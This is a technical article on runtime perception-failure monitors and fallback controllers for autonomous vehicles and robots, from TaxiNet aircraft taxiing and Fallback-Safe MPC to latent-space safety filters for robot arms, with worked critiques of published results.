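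The failure probabilities have the same weakness, because the model treats the network's errors at each step as independent. A misleading strip of paint can cause an error in every frame until the aircraft has passed it. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume a fixed set of conditions and independent images, and they describe the analysis as average-case, not worst-case.

The probabilities are also estimates from a limited number of images. The team calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but the calculation didn't finish within two hours when it covered more than four steps.

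### Calibration when conditions change

All of these calculations assume that the vehicle will meet the same mixture of conditions as the engineers did when they collected their data. If the mixture changes in a known way, the engineers can give the calibration images different weights. Suppose 20% of the unsafe calibration images are dark, but 50% of the unsafe images in operation will be. The engineers should then count each dark image 2.5 times and each bright one 0.625 times when they choose the threshold. This works only if the calibration set contains images of every kind that the vehicle will meet.

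Some conformal methods work for data that aren't exchangeable, but Sinha and colleagues say that engineers can't apply them repeatedly to the correlated images within one run.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) extends the Markov chain approach to changing conditions. The paper reports that TaxiNet put the heading in the right band for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. Pooling equal numbers of both would give an accuracy of about 73%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

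They therefore build a separate chain for each condition and join the chains together. For each condition, a list $b$ gives the probability of failing during that stretch from every possible starting state. A table $M$ gives the probabilities of finishing the stretch in each of the safe states. If the aircraft taxis in bright light and then in the dark, its total probability of failing is

$$b_{\text{bright}} + M_{\text{bright}}\, b_{\text{dark}}.$$

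The aircraft can fail in the bright stretch, or survive it and fail in the dark one. With only one safe state, a 1% risk in bright light and a 10% risk in the dark would give a total failure risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9%.

Watson and colleagues also give rules that bound the probability of failure when nobody knows in advance how often the light will change or in what order. The bound no longer depends on a fixed mixture of conditions, but it still requires an expert to list the conditions beforehand and supply representative images of each. A wet runway at dusk, for example, is covered only if the expert included it.

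## What a fallback controller must be able to do

An alarm prevents an accident only if the fallback controller can keep the vehicle safe starting from the state it is in when the alarm sounds. Chakraborty and colleagues call designing such a controller a complex task and offer their two taxiing fallbacks only as examples.

### The switching rule

Let $p(I)$ be the probability that the monitor gives of image $I$ being unsafe, and $1-\hat q$ the threshold for raising a flag. The command to the aircraft is

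$$u = \begin{cases} \pi(I) & \text{if } p(I) < 1-\hat q, \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}} & \text{if } p(I) \ge 1-\hat q. \end{cases}$$

The rule has no memory, and it doesn't check whether the fallback would succeed. What a flag achieves depends on what each controller would do from the current state:

| | Fallback would keep the aircraft on the runway | Fallback would let it leave |
|---|---|---|
| **TaxiNet would keep it on the runway** | A flag costs some time | A flag causes an accident |
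| **TaxiNet would let it leave** | A flag prevents an accident | A flag makes no difference |

An alarm therefore helps only in states that are unsafe under TaxiNet and safe under the fallback.

A false alarm can cause an accident if the fallback is crude. In the earlier example, the aircraft was 9.5 m from the centreline and pointing 10 degrees outward, and TaxiNet turned it back in time when its estimates were correct. If the monitor raises a false alarm there and the fallback brakes in a straight line at 1 m/s², the aircraft needs 12.5 m to stop from 5 m/s. Over that distance it moves 2.2 m further from the centreline and leaves the runway.

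When both controllers would fail, a better fallback might still save the aircraft. For example, putting more weight on heading saved the aircraft that was 9.5 m out and pointing 12 degrees outward. In other states, no fallback could save it. At 9.9 m out and 30 degrees outward, the aircraft crosses the edge in 0.04 seconds, which is the time between two images.

The monitor's training labels record only whether TaxiNet would fail, so engineers must check separately whether the fallback would work from the states the monitor flags.

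### Steering by satellite position

One of the two taxiing fallbacks replaces TaxiNet's estimates with a noisy satellite position and heading. The steering law stays the same:

$$\pi_{\text{fallback}} = \tan(-0.74\,p_{x,\text{GPS}} - 0.44\,\theta_{\text{GPS}}).$$

Chakraborty and colleagues simulate the GPS readings by adding random errors to the true values, with standard deviations of 1 m for distance and 1 degree for heading. They report a significant reduction in unsafe states, but show it only in a figure, without a percentage.

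The controller can steer well despite these errors because each one is independent of the last. The error in a single reading shifts the steering angle by about 0.9 degrees, but at 25 readings a second the shifts mostly cancel, and the heading wanders by only about 0.2 degrees over a second. A real receiver's error can last much longer than one reading. A constant 1 m error would still be harmless on this runway, leaving the aircraft 1 m from the centreline, but a constant 10 m error would not be.

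This fallback can't do better than TaxiNet would with perfect vision, because it uses the same steering law. It would fail in the 12-degree example above even without GPS noise.

If the aircraft always has a GPS position accurate to about a metre, it may not need an image classifier to detect failures. It could taxi by GPS all the time, or a simple monitor could compare the GPS position with TaxiNet's estimate, much as Cofer's monitors used independent position measurements. An image classifier makes more sense as the monitor when the fallback is expensive or available only for short periods, as a human operator would be.

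### Slowing the aircraft

The other fallback needs no extra position sensor. It reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s each time the monitor flags an image, so the aircraft stops if the flags continue for long enough. Gupta and colleagues introduced this fallback in 2023, and Chakraborty and colleagues used it in 2024. The papers describe no change to the steering, so TaxiNet presumably continues to steer from the flagged images.

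Both studies recomputed the tube with the monitor and the fallback in the loop:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of starting states, TaxiNet alone | 25.75% | 25.75% |
| Unsafe share with monitor and slowing | 18.24% | 14.83% |
| Relative reduction | 29% | 42% |

The 42% is a reduction in the share of starting states that lead to failure, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe it as a reduction in the number of closed-loop failures. The share counts every state equally, but an aircraft in ordinary use spends most of its time near the centreline. If one misleading strip of paint caused all the failures in a year of taxiing, a fallback that helped only near the edges could shrink the tube by 42% without preventing any of them, while one that dealt only with the strip would prevent them all and barely change the tube.

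The matching 25.75% baselines are also puzzling, because the 2024 study used a longer horizon and a wider range of positions. A third of the states in that wider range are already off the runway, so the unsafe share would have to be at least 33%. The 25.75% probably comes from the 2023 tube or its narrower range.

If both studies used the narrower range of 11 m, the fallback did better than the relative reductions suggest. Slowing removed 45% of the unsafe states in 2023 and 66% in 2024, excluding the 9% of states already off the runway. The improvement might come from the lower threshold, since a monitor that flags more images also triggers braking more often, but neither study tested this.

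The extra computation slows the system from 33 to 25 images a second. At 5 m/s, the aircraft then moves 20 cm between images instead of 15 cm, which hardly matters for taxiing.

### Leaving the runway later

The more often the speed is cut, the harder the aircraft brakes. If every image is flagged and the speed is cut once per image, at 25 images a second, the aircraft decelerates at 0.25 m/s² and stops after 20 seconds and 50 m.

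| Time since first flag | Speed | Distance covered | Distance at a constant 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 3 m/s | 32 m | 40 m |
| 10 s | 2.5 m/s | 37.5 m | 50 m |
| 20 s | 0 m/s | 50 m | 100 m |

After 8 seconds the aircraft is still moving at 3 m/s. It has covered 32 m, which would take 6.4 seconds at full speed. If it follows the same path over the ground, an 8-second tube with braking contains the same states as a 6.4-second tube without braking. Some of the reported reduction could come from accidents that happen after the 8 seconds the calculation covers.

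A slower aircraft follows the same path if its steering makes its rate of turn proportional to its speed, as in the model of Katz and colleagues.

On that model, this fallback saves none of the aircraft in the 8-second tube, because they all leave the runway within 40 m and stopping takes 50 m. An aircraft that would have crossed the edge after exactly 8 seconds crosses it at the same place with the fallback, but after 11 seconds and at 2.2 m/s, so it would be wrongly counted as saved in a calculation that covers only 8 seconds.

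Slowing helps more under the equations in the taxiing papers, which set the rate of turn equal to $u$ at every speed, so a slower aircraft turns more sharply and drifts less while it turns. This turning equation matches the model of Katz and colleagues only at 5 m/s. If the researchers lowered $v$ without changing the equation, their simulated aircraft turned more sharply as it slowed. A real aircraft could do the same if its steering system turned the front wheel further at low speed, but the papers don't discuss this.

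Even a more agile aircraft needs to slow down early. In the earlier fatal example, entering at 4.4 m/s instead of 5 m/s would have kept the aircraft on the runway with the turning equation unchanged. But slowing to 4.4 m/s takes 60 flagged images, or 2.4 seconds, and the aircraft crossed the edge after about 0.9 seconds. Braking from the start of the example lowers the 10.05 m peak by only about 1 cm.

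Slowing also does little against a persistent error. At constant speed, the aircraft that drifted towards a line on the shoulder left the runway after 9 seconds. If the monitor flags every image and the aircraft slows, it still leaves the runway, after about 14 seconds if its rate of turn falls with speed and about 15 if it doesn't. In both cases, the 10-second tube would reclassify this starting state from unsafe to safe, because it covers only the first 10 seconds.

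A slower exit is still better than a fast one because it does less damage and gives a person more time to intervene. Slowing can also prevent an exit if the error is brief, since the aircraft covers less ground while the estimate is wrong.

Continuing the calculation for 20 seconds, until a continuously flagged aircraft has stopped, would show how many of the saved states are really safe. The calculation would also need speed as a fourth state variable, because an aircraft that has slowed to 2 m/s will follow a different path from one in the same position at 5 m/s. Neither paper describes how its tube calculation tracked speed.

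### How early the alarm has to come

An aircraft at speed $v$ that would leave the runway in $t$ seconds has a distance $vt$ in which to stop. With a deceleration $a$, stopping takes $v^2/2a$, so braking works only if

$$a \ge \frac{v}{2t}.$$

An aircraft moving at 5 m/s with 8 seconds left must brake at 0.31 m/s² or more to stop in time, which means cutting its speed by at least 0.0125 m/s per image instead of 0.01. With 1 second left, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. The taxiing fallback brakes at the same gentle rate in both cases.

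Engineers can also use the formula to match a monitor to its fallback. If the fallback needs 50 m to stop the aircraft from 5 m/s, an 8-second warning is too short, so they should lengthen the horizon or make the fallback brake harder. With a longer horizon, the monitor flags more images, including many taken when the aircraft could still wait several seconds before braking.

If a fallback cuts speed by a fixed amount with each image, the aircraft brakes less sharply when the computer slows down. At 10 images a second, cuts of 0.01 m/s would take 50 seconds and 125 m to stop an aircraft flying at 5 m/s. A fallback should instead set its deceleration in metres per second squared.

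### Switching back too soon

The fallback's tube is computed as if the fallback stays in control, but the switching rule returns control to TaxiNet after a single unflagged image. Flagged and unflagged images may alternate near the boundary of TaxiNet's tube, where Gupta and colleagues found most of the monitor's mistakes.

This matters most with the GPS fallback. In the earlier example of a painted strip 8 m out, the correct steering angle was −3.7 degrees and TaxiNet's was +2.2. If the monitor flags every other image, the steering angle averages about −0.7 degrees, and the aircraft turns back at a fifth of the proper rate. If it flags fewer than about 38% of the images, the aircraft turns the wrong way on average, even with a working fallback.

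If the monitor flags every other image, the slowing fallback brakes half as much, and the aircraft takes 40 seconds and 100 m to stop. The papers don't say whether the speed returns to 5 m/s when TaxiNet resumes control.

A perfect monitor could safely switch back and forth between TaxiNet and the fallback, provided that the fallback works everywhere on the boundary of the tube. It would return control only when TaxiNet could taxi safely for the full horizon, and raise another flag as soon as that changed. A real monitor needs protection against its own mistakes. It could require a second or two of unflagged images before it returns control, or leave the fallback in control until a person intervenes. A longer wait gives the fallback more time to work but also prolongs the interruption caused by a brief false alarm.

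The monitor's labels are based on a speed of 5 m/s, so a fallback that slows the aircraft can make them wrong, and many of the flags will then be unnecessary. If the aircraft stops, the camera keeps taking the same picture, the monitor keeps flagging it, and the aircraft can't move again without help.

Steering by GPS at a constant 5 m/s avoids this, since TaxiNet's chance of success depends on where the aircraft is, not on how it got there. But a fallback that takes a new path can reach positions or angles that the training images didn't cover. It also changes how often the monitor receives each kind of image, so error rates from the original runs may no longer apply.

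Sinha and colleagues deal with this change by collecting their calibration runs with the same controller they later deploy. During these runs, a supervisor with access to the true position triggers the fallback when the vision system fails, so the runs include the effects of the new controller and are safe to collect.

### Keeping an escape route open

In Sinha and colleagues' Fallback-Safe MPC, the ordinary controller must keep the fallback usable. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version makes two plans each time, one for the task and one for an escape if the vision system fails.

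The escape plan must end in a recovery set. This is a set of safe states in which the vehicle can remain indefinitely without its vision system. A quadrotor that has landed with its motors off is in such a set, because it doesn't need to know where it is to stay there. Formally, let $x$ be the state, $f$ the function that gives the next state, and $w$ a disturbance such as wind, which lies in a known set $\mathcal W$. Let $g(x)$ be the measurements that still work without vision. A recovery policy $\pi_R$ uses only those measurements, and $\mathcal X_R$ is a recovery set if

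$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in \mathcal X_R \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal X_R,\; w \in \mathcal W.$$

The controller also needs a limit on how wrong the vision system can be in normal operation. In the taxiing experiment, this is the 1.3 m and 7 degrees beyond which an error counts as a perception fault. For each possible escape plan, the controller works out $\mathcal R_k$, the set of all states the vehicle could be in after $k$ steps, given these errors and disturbances. An acceptable plan covering $T+1$ steps must satisfy

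$$\mathcal R_k \subseteq \mathcal X \;\text{ for } k = 0,\dots,T, \qquad \mathcal R_{T+1} \subseteq \mathcal X_R,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of safe states. Every command must also be within the vehicle's limits.

Finally, both plans must begin with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm one step later, the vehicle has already carried out the first step of the escape plan and can continue with the second. The remaining steps use only measurements from sensors that still work, so the failed vision system no longer affects the vehicle. When the plan ends, the recovery policy takes over.

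Here is how this restricts an aircraft that must stay within 6 m of the centreline. Suppose it appears to be pointing 5 degrees outward at 5 m/s. The true heading could be 12 degrees. If it travels for one more second and then brakes in a straight line at 1 m/s², it covers 17.5 m and drifts 3.6 m sideways. Its distance estimate could also be 1.3 m too low. The escape plan is therefore acceptable only if the estimated distance is at most

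$$6 - 1.3 - 3.6 = 1.1\ \text{m}.$$

Further out, the controller has to slow down, turn inward or find an escape plan that steers while braking, all before anything has gone wrong. The braking rate and heading in this example are invented, but the limits come from the taxiing experiment.

### What the theorem requires

Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle always stays within its limits if all of these conditions hold:

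- The controller has an accurate model of the vehicle, and disturbances stay within the known set.
- The measurements used by the fallback remain accurate after the vision system fails.
- A recovery set exists, and in normal operation the recovery policy keeps both the true state and the estimated state inside it.
- An acceptable escape plan exists at the start, when there is no alarm.
- The monitor raises an alarm no later than the first perception fault.

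The proof shows that if the vehicle has an acceptable escape plan now, it will also have one at the next step. It can form the new plan by dropping the step it has just carried out and adding one step of the recovery policy at the end. The shortened plan is still safe because the new estimate can only narrow down the states that the old plan already allowed for, and the added step keeps the vehicle in the recovery set. The vehicle therefore always has an acceptable plan until an alarm triggers its use.

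This resembles the Simplex test, except that the planner builds the test into every command. The alarm can come at the same step as the fault because the vehicle uses the escape plan from the previous step, when the estimate was still good.

The theorem shows that a bound on missed faults implies a bound on accidents. If the monitor is calibrated run by run, as described earlier, and misses at most 10% of faults, at least 90% of runs are safe.

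Some of the conditions hold only approximately in the experiments. When an aircraft has stopped just inside the 6 m limit, its estimated position can be outside the limit, so the condition on the estimated state fails. Sinha and colleagues handle this by also triggering the fallback whenever the controller can't find an acceptable plan. For nonlinear vehicles, computing every possible state is difficult, so they propose checking a finite sample of errors and disturbances. A plan could still fail under a combination that the sample missed.

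### Trials with a quadrotor and an aircraft

The quadrotor trials show why the escape plan has to exist before the failure. They simulate a simplified quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, in wind that can push it sideways at about 0.33 m/s. Its vision system normally reports a position within 5 cm of the truth in each direction, but after a failure it reports random positions up to 10 m from the origin.

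In the first trial, the quadrotor tries to land using vision. Its recovery set is all heights of at least 2 m, from which it can climb away without knowing its position. Vision fails 1.5 seconds into the run. The quadrotor crashes under a standard robust controller, which assumes that vision always works, but Fallback-Safe MPC aborts the landing and flies it away.

In the second trial, a road 2 m wide lies between the quadrotor and its goal. The quadrotor can land safely on either side of the road but not on it. Fallback-Safe MPC keeps a landing on the near side available, slows down, and crosses only when it has found a plan that reaches the far side. The comparison controller flies normally and looks for an escape only after vision fails. By then it has no safe option and lands on the road.

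Both examples are single scenarios in which the quadrotor has a perfect monitor. They illustrate the method well but don't measure how often it would work.

The taxiing experiment tests the planner with a real monitor. The aircraft aims for 5 m/s and plans in one-second steps over a five-second horizon. The recovery set contains every stopped position within 6 m of the centreline. The escape plan must stop the aircraft within six steps, so from 5 m/s it must brake at an average of at least 0.83 m/s², over three times as hard as in the slowing example.

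Each run has a one in three chance of a disturbance, such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur. The disturbance begins after 13 to 19 seconds and builds up over the next 5. At the 10% risk level, none of the 900 test runs exceeded the limits. The gradual start probably makes detection easier, because the images begin to look unusual before the estimates become bad enough to count as a fault. A sudden camera failure would be a harder test of the monitor, although the theorem covers that case if the alarm sounds immediately.

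This design has a much better argument for why the aircraft will stop in time than the Southern California fallback does, but it also requires much more. Engineers have to replace the ordinary controller with one that plans, and the vision system must produce a position estimate with a known normal error. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues' switch can be added to a network that turns pixels directly into commands.

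A fallback controller that stops the vehicle must also leave it somewhere it can safely stay. The recovery set in the taxiing experiment treats an aircraft stopped on the runway as safe forever. The aircraft cannot leave the runway while stopped, but another aircraft could hit it. A car may have to keep moving with the traffic to recover safely.

### Learned recovery manoeuvres

Before these formal methods, researchers had taught drones to use experience to recover from failures. In *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Saxena (2017) described a system for a quadrotor flying through a forest. It learned to recognise when vision was likely to fail and to choose the manoeuvre most likely to help. In flight tests, the learned manoeuvres helped the quadrotor recover from perception failures.

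A second system, Saxena's, could manoeuvre before any failure. It did so whenever it predicted that the manoeuvre would improve the flight, whether or not the image was reliable. This avoids one weakness of the taxiing switch, which predicts what will happen if TaxiNet continues but not what will happen if the fallback takes over.

Learning a fallback manoeuvre from past flights also makes sense in a forest, where the best response may depend on the scene and a safe landing spot may be hard to define. But success in those flights doesn't prove that the manoeuvre will be safe among different trees. If engineers can find a recovery set, it provides that proof.

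### Correcting the estimate instead of switching

Miao and colleagues (2026) keep the original controller in charge and have it act as if the system were in the most dangerous state consistent with the estimate. Their method therefore doesn't rely on an alarm, which could be missed, or on a handover to another controller.

A fallback controller that chooses its command for the riskiest possible state needs a measure of risk under which any command that keeps one state safe also keeps every less risky state safe. Braking for a car ahead usually meets this condition, since braking hard enough for a car 10 m away is also hard enough for one 20 m away.

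Steering is more difficult. Suppose fog makes it impossible to tell whether an aircraft is 9 m to the left of the centreline or 9 m to the right. A sharp turn that keeps it on the runway in one case sends it off in the other, so no risk measure can validly rank the two states. Stopping could work in both cases. Correction therefore suits moderate errors, but a vehicle that may lose its vision altogether still needs a fallback. Miao and colleagues also chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error, so its ranking of states is unproven.

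Their results depended heavily on the steering controller. They tested three controllers, each in 15 driving scenarios that were unsafe without correction:

| Steering controller | Scenarios made safe |
|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley | 12 of 15 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 of 15 |

The roads, weather and vision system were the same for all three controllers. Miao and colleagues explain the 12 failures by noting that, on separate test data, the true state was outside the set considered possible for 8.8% of the samples. But the kinematic controller succeeded on every road and in all the bad weather where the others sometimes failed. It may have avoided the situations in which the set was wrong, or tolerated them better. In either case, engineers can't judge the correction method separately from the controller that will use it.

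Retraining the vision network is another way to reduce the need for a fallback. Chakraborty and colleagues added images from TaxiNet's unsafe states to its original training data, labelled with the true distance and heading. The retrained network had a 20% smaller tube, and its prediction error fell by 10% over 125 random runs at Atlanta. But some states that had been safe at Atlanta became unsafe. The aircraft also still failed where another runway joined from the right, a feature missing from the added images. The monitor would also need new labels for the retrained network.

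## Learning closed-loop failure from driving logs and robot trials

The taxiing aircraft is unusually easy to study because three numbers describe its state, nothing else moves on the runway, and X-Plane can draw the view from any position. Researchers have none of these advantages on a busy street or at a workbench, so they need other ways to find out which situations lead to failure.

### Other drivers and spilled sweets

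A simple model of a car has four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. A second car adds four more. Describing the second car relative to the first reduces the total to five, but a grid with 101 points on each axis would still have about 10 billion points for that one pair.

Neural tubes can handle more variables than grids, but they can't predict what another driver will do. The aircraft's state and TaxiNet together determine what happens on the runway over the next 10 seconds, whereas in traffic the same starting state may or may not lead to a collision, depending on whether another driver brakes.

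Robot arms raise a different difficulty, since the objects they handle can be hard to model. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had an arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Equations for how sweets slide around in a soft bag are extremely hard to write, and they consider existing simulators inadequate for this. The camera also can't see into the bag, so an image doesn't reveal the full state.

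### Which missed objects matter

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Antonante and colleagues (2023), starts from a perception failure that another program has found, such as a car that the radar reports but the camera-based detector missed. The method then builds a plausible scene by adding the missing car to the perceived scene. A prediction network generates many possible futures for the other road users in both scenes, and a cost function rates how dangerous the autonomous vehicle's current plan would be in each future.

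Let $A$ be the cost of the plan in a random future of the perceived scene, and $B$ its cost in the plausible scene. The relative risk is

$$R = P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta),$$

where $\theta$ is a cost that $A$ stays at or below with probability $p$, such as 95%. This is the chance that the plan is dangerous in the corrected scene, given that it looked acceptable in the perceived one.

The samples from the two scenes are separate, so they don't reveal how $A$ and $B$ vary together. But if $v$ is the probability that $B$ is at most $\theta$, the two costs can't both be that low more often than the smaller of $p$ and $v$. Therefore

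$$R \ge 1 - \frac{\min(p, v)}{p}.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound, after an allowance for sampling error, is above 0.9. With 1,000 futures per scene and 90% confidence, the allowance is 3.9 percentage points. For $p$ = 95%, an alarm then requires at least 944 futures in the plausible scene to have a higher cost than the 989th-lowest in the perceived scene.

The best published results use $p$ = 99%. The formula adds 3.9 points to this, which gives more than 100%, so the test as printed could never raise an alarm. The software presumably uses the highest sampled cost instead, in which case the stated confidence no longer applies. About 15,000 samples per scene would fix this.

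Because the measure compares two scenes, it does not capture dangers the car has already perceived. If a correctly detected vehicle cuts in front, the plan is risky in both scenes, so the monitor does not flag it and the planner must handle the danger.

Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 hand-designed scenarios in nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives with a simulator. They added faults such as missed pedestrians, imaginary obstacles and wrong speeds. The monitor flagged 22 of the 24 scenarios in which the simulated car crashed and 5 of the 76 in which it didn't. They also tried a reachability method that assumes both vehicles steer towards a collision. Judging from its published scores, it flagged 23 of the scenarios with a crash and 71 of those without one, so a car that braked for every alarm would brake in 94 of the 100 scenarios.

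The first alarm came 4.7 seconds before the crash on average, with a median of 3.0 seconds. That may be enough time to brake, but the experiment didn't include any manoeuvre after the alarm. The plausible scenes were the true scenes with small random errors added, so the test measures how well the method judges a known perception failure, but not how well a car could find the failure.

### Planning on one scene and scoring on another

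The risk calculation takes about 0.3 seconds, mostly because the prediction network is slow. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, do the slow work before the car drives and train a network called SPARQ to predict the answer. They make the training labels from nuPlan recordings of Las Vegas:

1. Take a recorded scene and choose a random position in it.
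2. If there is a vehicle nearby, delete it to create the perceived scene. If not, keep the perceived scene as it is and add an extra vehicle to the scene used for scoring.
3. Run a planner on the perceived scene to generate possible trajectories.
4. Score each trajectory on the scene that contains the missing vehicle.
5. Train SPARQ to predict the score from the perceived scene, the trajectory, and the missing vehicle's position and velocity.

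The score depends on seven traffic rules in order of importance. Avoiding collisions comes first, followed by staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the speed limit. Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues divide the scores into safe, risky and critical, with boundaries based on how the scores were distributed. The training set contains about 1.5 million altered scenes.

While the car drives, SPARQ rates about 256 plans every 24 milliseconds, or 42 batches a second. If it rates the current plan as unsafe, the car can switch to a better-rated one. In one example, SPARQ picked a left lane change because another vehicle blocked the lane on the right. In another, with a kerb on one side and a car on the other, it found no safe plan and picked a risky one that went off the road to get around the missed vehicle.

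SPARQ's accuracy and recall are both about 90% when averaged over the three classes, and Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues report 8.1% false positives and 8.5% false negatives. SPARQ flags 92% of critical plans, but only 72% of the plans it flags are critical. For every 100 critical plans, it therefore also flags about 36 that are not critical. The most cautious reachability method in the comparison flags 99 of every 100 critical plans, along with about 230 that are not critical.

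These rates apply to individual plans and can be misleading when the car has to choose a recovery plan from a large set. Suppose 250 of 256 plans are critical and 6 are acceptable. If SPARQ misses 8% of the critical plans, it will rate 20 of them as acceptable. Even if it rates all 6 good plans correctly, about three quarters of the plans it rates as acceptable would be critical. Good plans are scarcest in emergencies, when the car most needs a reliable recovery. A test that drove the chosen plans would measure this risk, but the published evaluation only scores them.

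The labels also describe a fixed plan, whereas a real car replans many times a second. It might detect the vehicle it missed half a second later and brake, so some plans labeled critical would be harmless. The taxiing labels, by contrast, reflect every later image and command.

SPARQ's greatest limitation is that it doesn't use camera images. A separate perception monitor must report any missed vehicle and its position and speed. During training, this report is always exact. If the monitor reports nothing, SPARQ receives the same incomplete scene as the planner and has no basis for flagging the plan. If the monitor reported 80% of missed vehicles and SPARQ flagged 92% of the resulting critical plans, together they would catch only about 74%.

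SPARQ filtered out 96% of the base planner's unsafe plans in scenes without a perception failure. This suggests it is useful as a general check on the planner, but the car had already perceived the hazards in those scenes.

### Reachability inside a learned model

Nakamura and colleagues work directly from images and need no separate report of what the vision system missed. They train a world model, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state, $z$, and predicts how that state changes when the robot acts. People then label images in which a failure is already visible, such as sweets on the table. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give the latent states of these images negative values and all others positive values.

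The remaining step is a reachability calculation on the latent states:

$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the world model's prediction of the next latent state after action $a$. As in the taxiing calculation, $V$ records the worst moment still to come, but here the robot always takes the best available action. A negative value therefore means that nothing the robot does will prevent the failure.

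The action that gives the maximum is the fallback, so one calculation produces both the monitor and the fallback controller. Suppose $\ell$ is 1 because nothing has spilled yet. Yanking the bag would lead to a state with value −0.5, and lifting it slowly to a state with value 0.6. The current state's value is 0.6, so the robot can still avoid a spill. If its ordinary controller proposes the yank, the filter rejects it because of the −0.5 and substitutes the slow lift.

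This avoids a weakness of the taxiing monitor, which can raise an alarm too late for the fallback to help. However, this fallback chooses its actions from the same camera images as the monitor. If the camera fails, the robot loses both, whereas a fallback with a recovery set is designed to work without vision.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which they could compute the exact answer. The latent monitor rated about 1.4% of unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of safe states as unsafe. The fallback avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states where this was possible.

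They then had a simulated arm lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one run, the value function turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier recognised a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The table compares the filter with SQRL, an earlier method that blocks actions when the estimated risk is above a set limit. The figures are percentages of 50 runs.

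| | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Latent filter | 80 | 20 | 0 |

The latent filter did best in every column, although chance could explain part of the difference between 18 accidents without it and 10 with it.

For the bag of Skittles, the training data were 1,300 recorded attempts, including 1,000 random movements and 150 deliberate spills. The researchers also trained a controller to lift the bag by the wrong end. The filter cut the number of runs in which this controller spilled sweets by 63.6%, which with 15 runs must mean a fall from 11 to 4. The filter also stopped a human operator from pulling the bag up sharply, but let the operator move it from side to side at a lower speed.

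A world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained one for a simulated car without examples of the car entering a particular danger zone. When they used it to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions would let the car drive into the danger zone.

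Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the filter treats the situation as a failure, even if the predicted outcome looks safe:

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The reachability calculation then finds actions that keep the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, using recordings of familiar situations. This limits how often the filter rejects familiar movements, but it can't bound how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none.

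Other work adjusts the filter while the robot is running. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), the filter compares each prediction with the latent state inferred from the next observation and becomes more cautious when they differ a lot. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the robot an image of an outcome to avoid, so the definition of failure can change after training.

Neither change can restore information that the image encoder has discarded, a limit that *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* also points out.

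### Failing a task and causing harm

The Skittles filter prevents a specific kind of damage, while many monitors for robot arms predict whether the robot will complete its task. Researchers call both damage and an incomplete task "failure", so the two are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other. For example, a robot might freeze in front of a shelf without harming anything, or it might put a plate on the shelf as intended but knock a glass to the floor.

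The red and green blocks show how much it matters whether a filter is judged by task failure or by harm. With the stricter limit, SQRL failed to complete the task safely in 92% of runs, compared with 36% for the arm without a filter. But it did less harm, knocking over red blocks in 22% of runs instead of 36%.

A monitor trained on task outcomes learns from labels that don't record harm done during the task. If the robot breaks a glass and then finishes the job, the whole run counts as a success, and the monitor learns to treat those images as normal. If the robot waits for a person to move their hand and runs out of time, the run counts as a failure, and the monitor learns to raise an alarm when the robot waits. The monitor's recall measures the fraction of unfinished tasks it would catch, which may be only weakly related to how many accidents it would prevent.

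### Reading the robot's own network

Three recent monitors for robot arms use very different evidence. SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025) reads signals inside the network that controls the robot. ReAP (Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates camera images and the robot's proposed actions. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor developed at Siemens that follows the stages of a task on camera.

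| | SAFE | ReAP | RoboMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | The task is not completed | The task is not completed | An execution error, such as a missed grasp |
| Source of labels | One outcome per run | One outcome per run | Annotations throughout each run |
| What the monitor receives | The controller's internal signals | Camera images and proposed actions | The instruction and recent camera images |
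| After an alarm | Stop or call a person (proposed) | Nothing; the alarm is recorded | A preset recovery routine |

SAFE detects failures in vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Gu and colleagues found that when such a model is failing, its internal signals tend to look similar whatever the task. A small network with one or two layers can therefore learn to recognise failure on some tasks and then monitor the model on others. This adds less than a millisecond of computing time.

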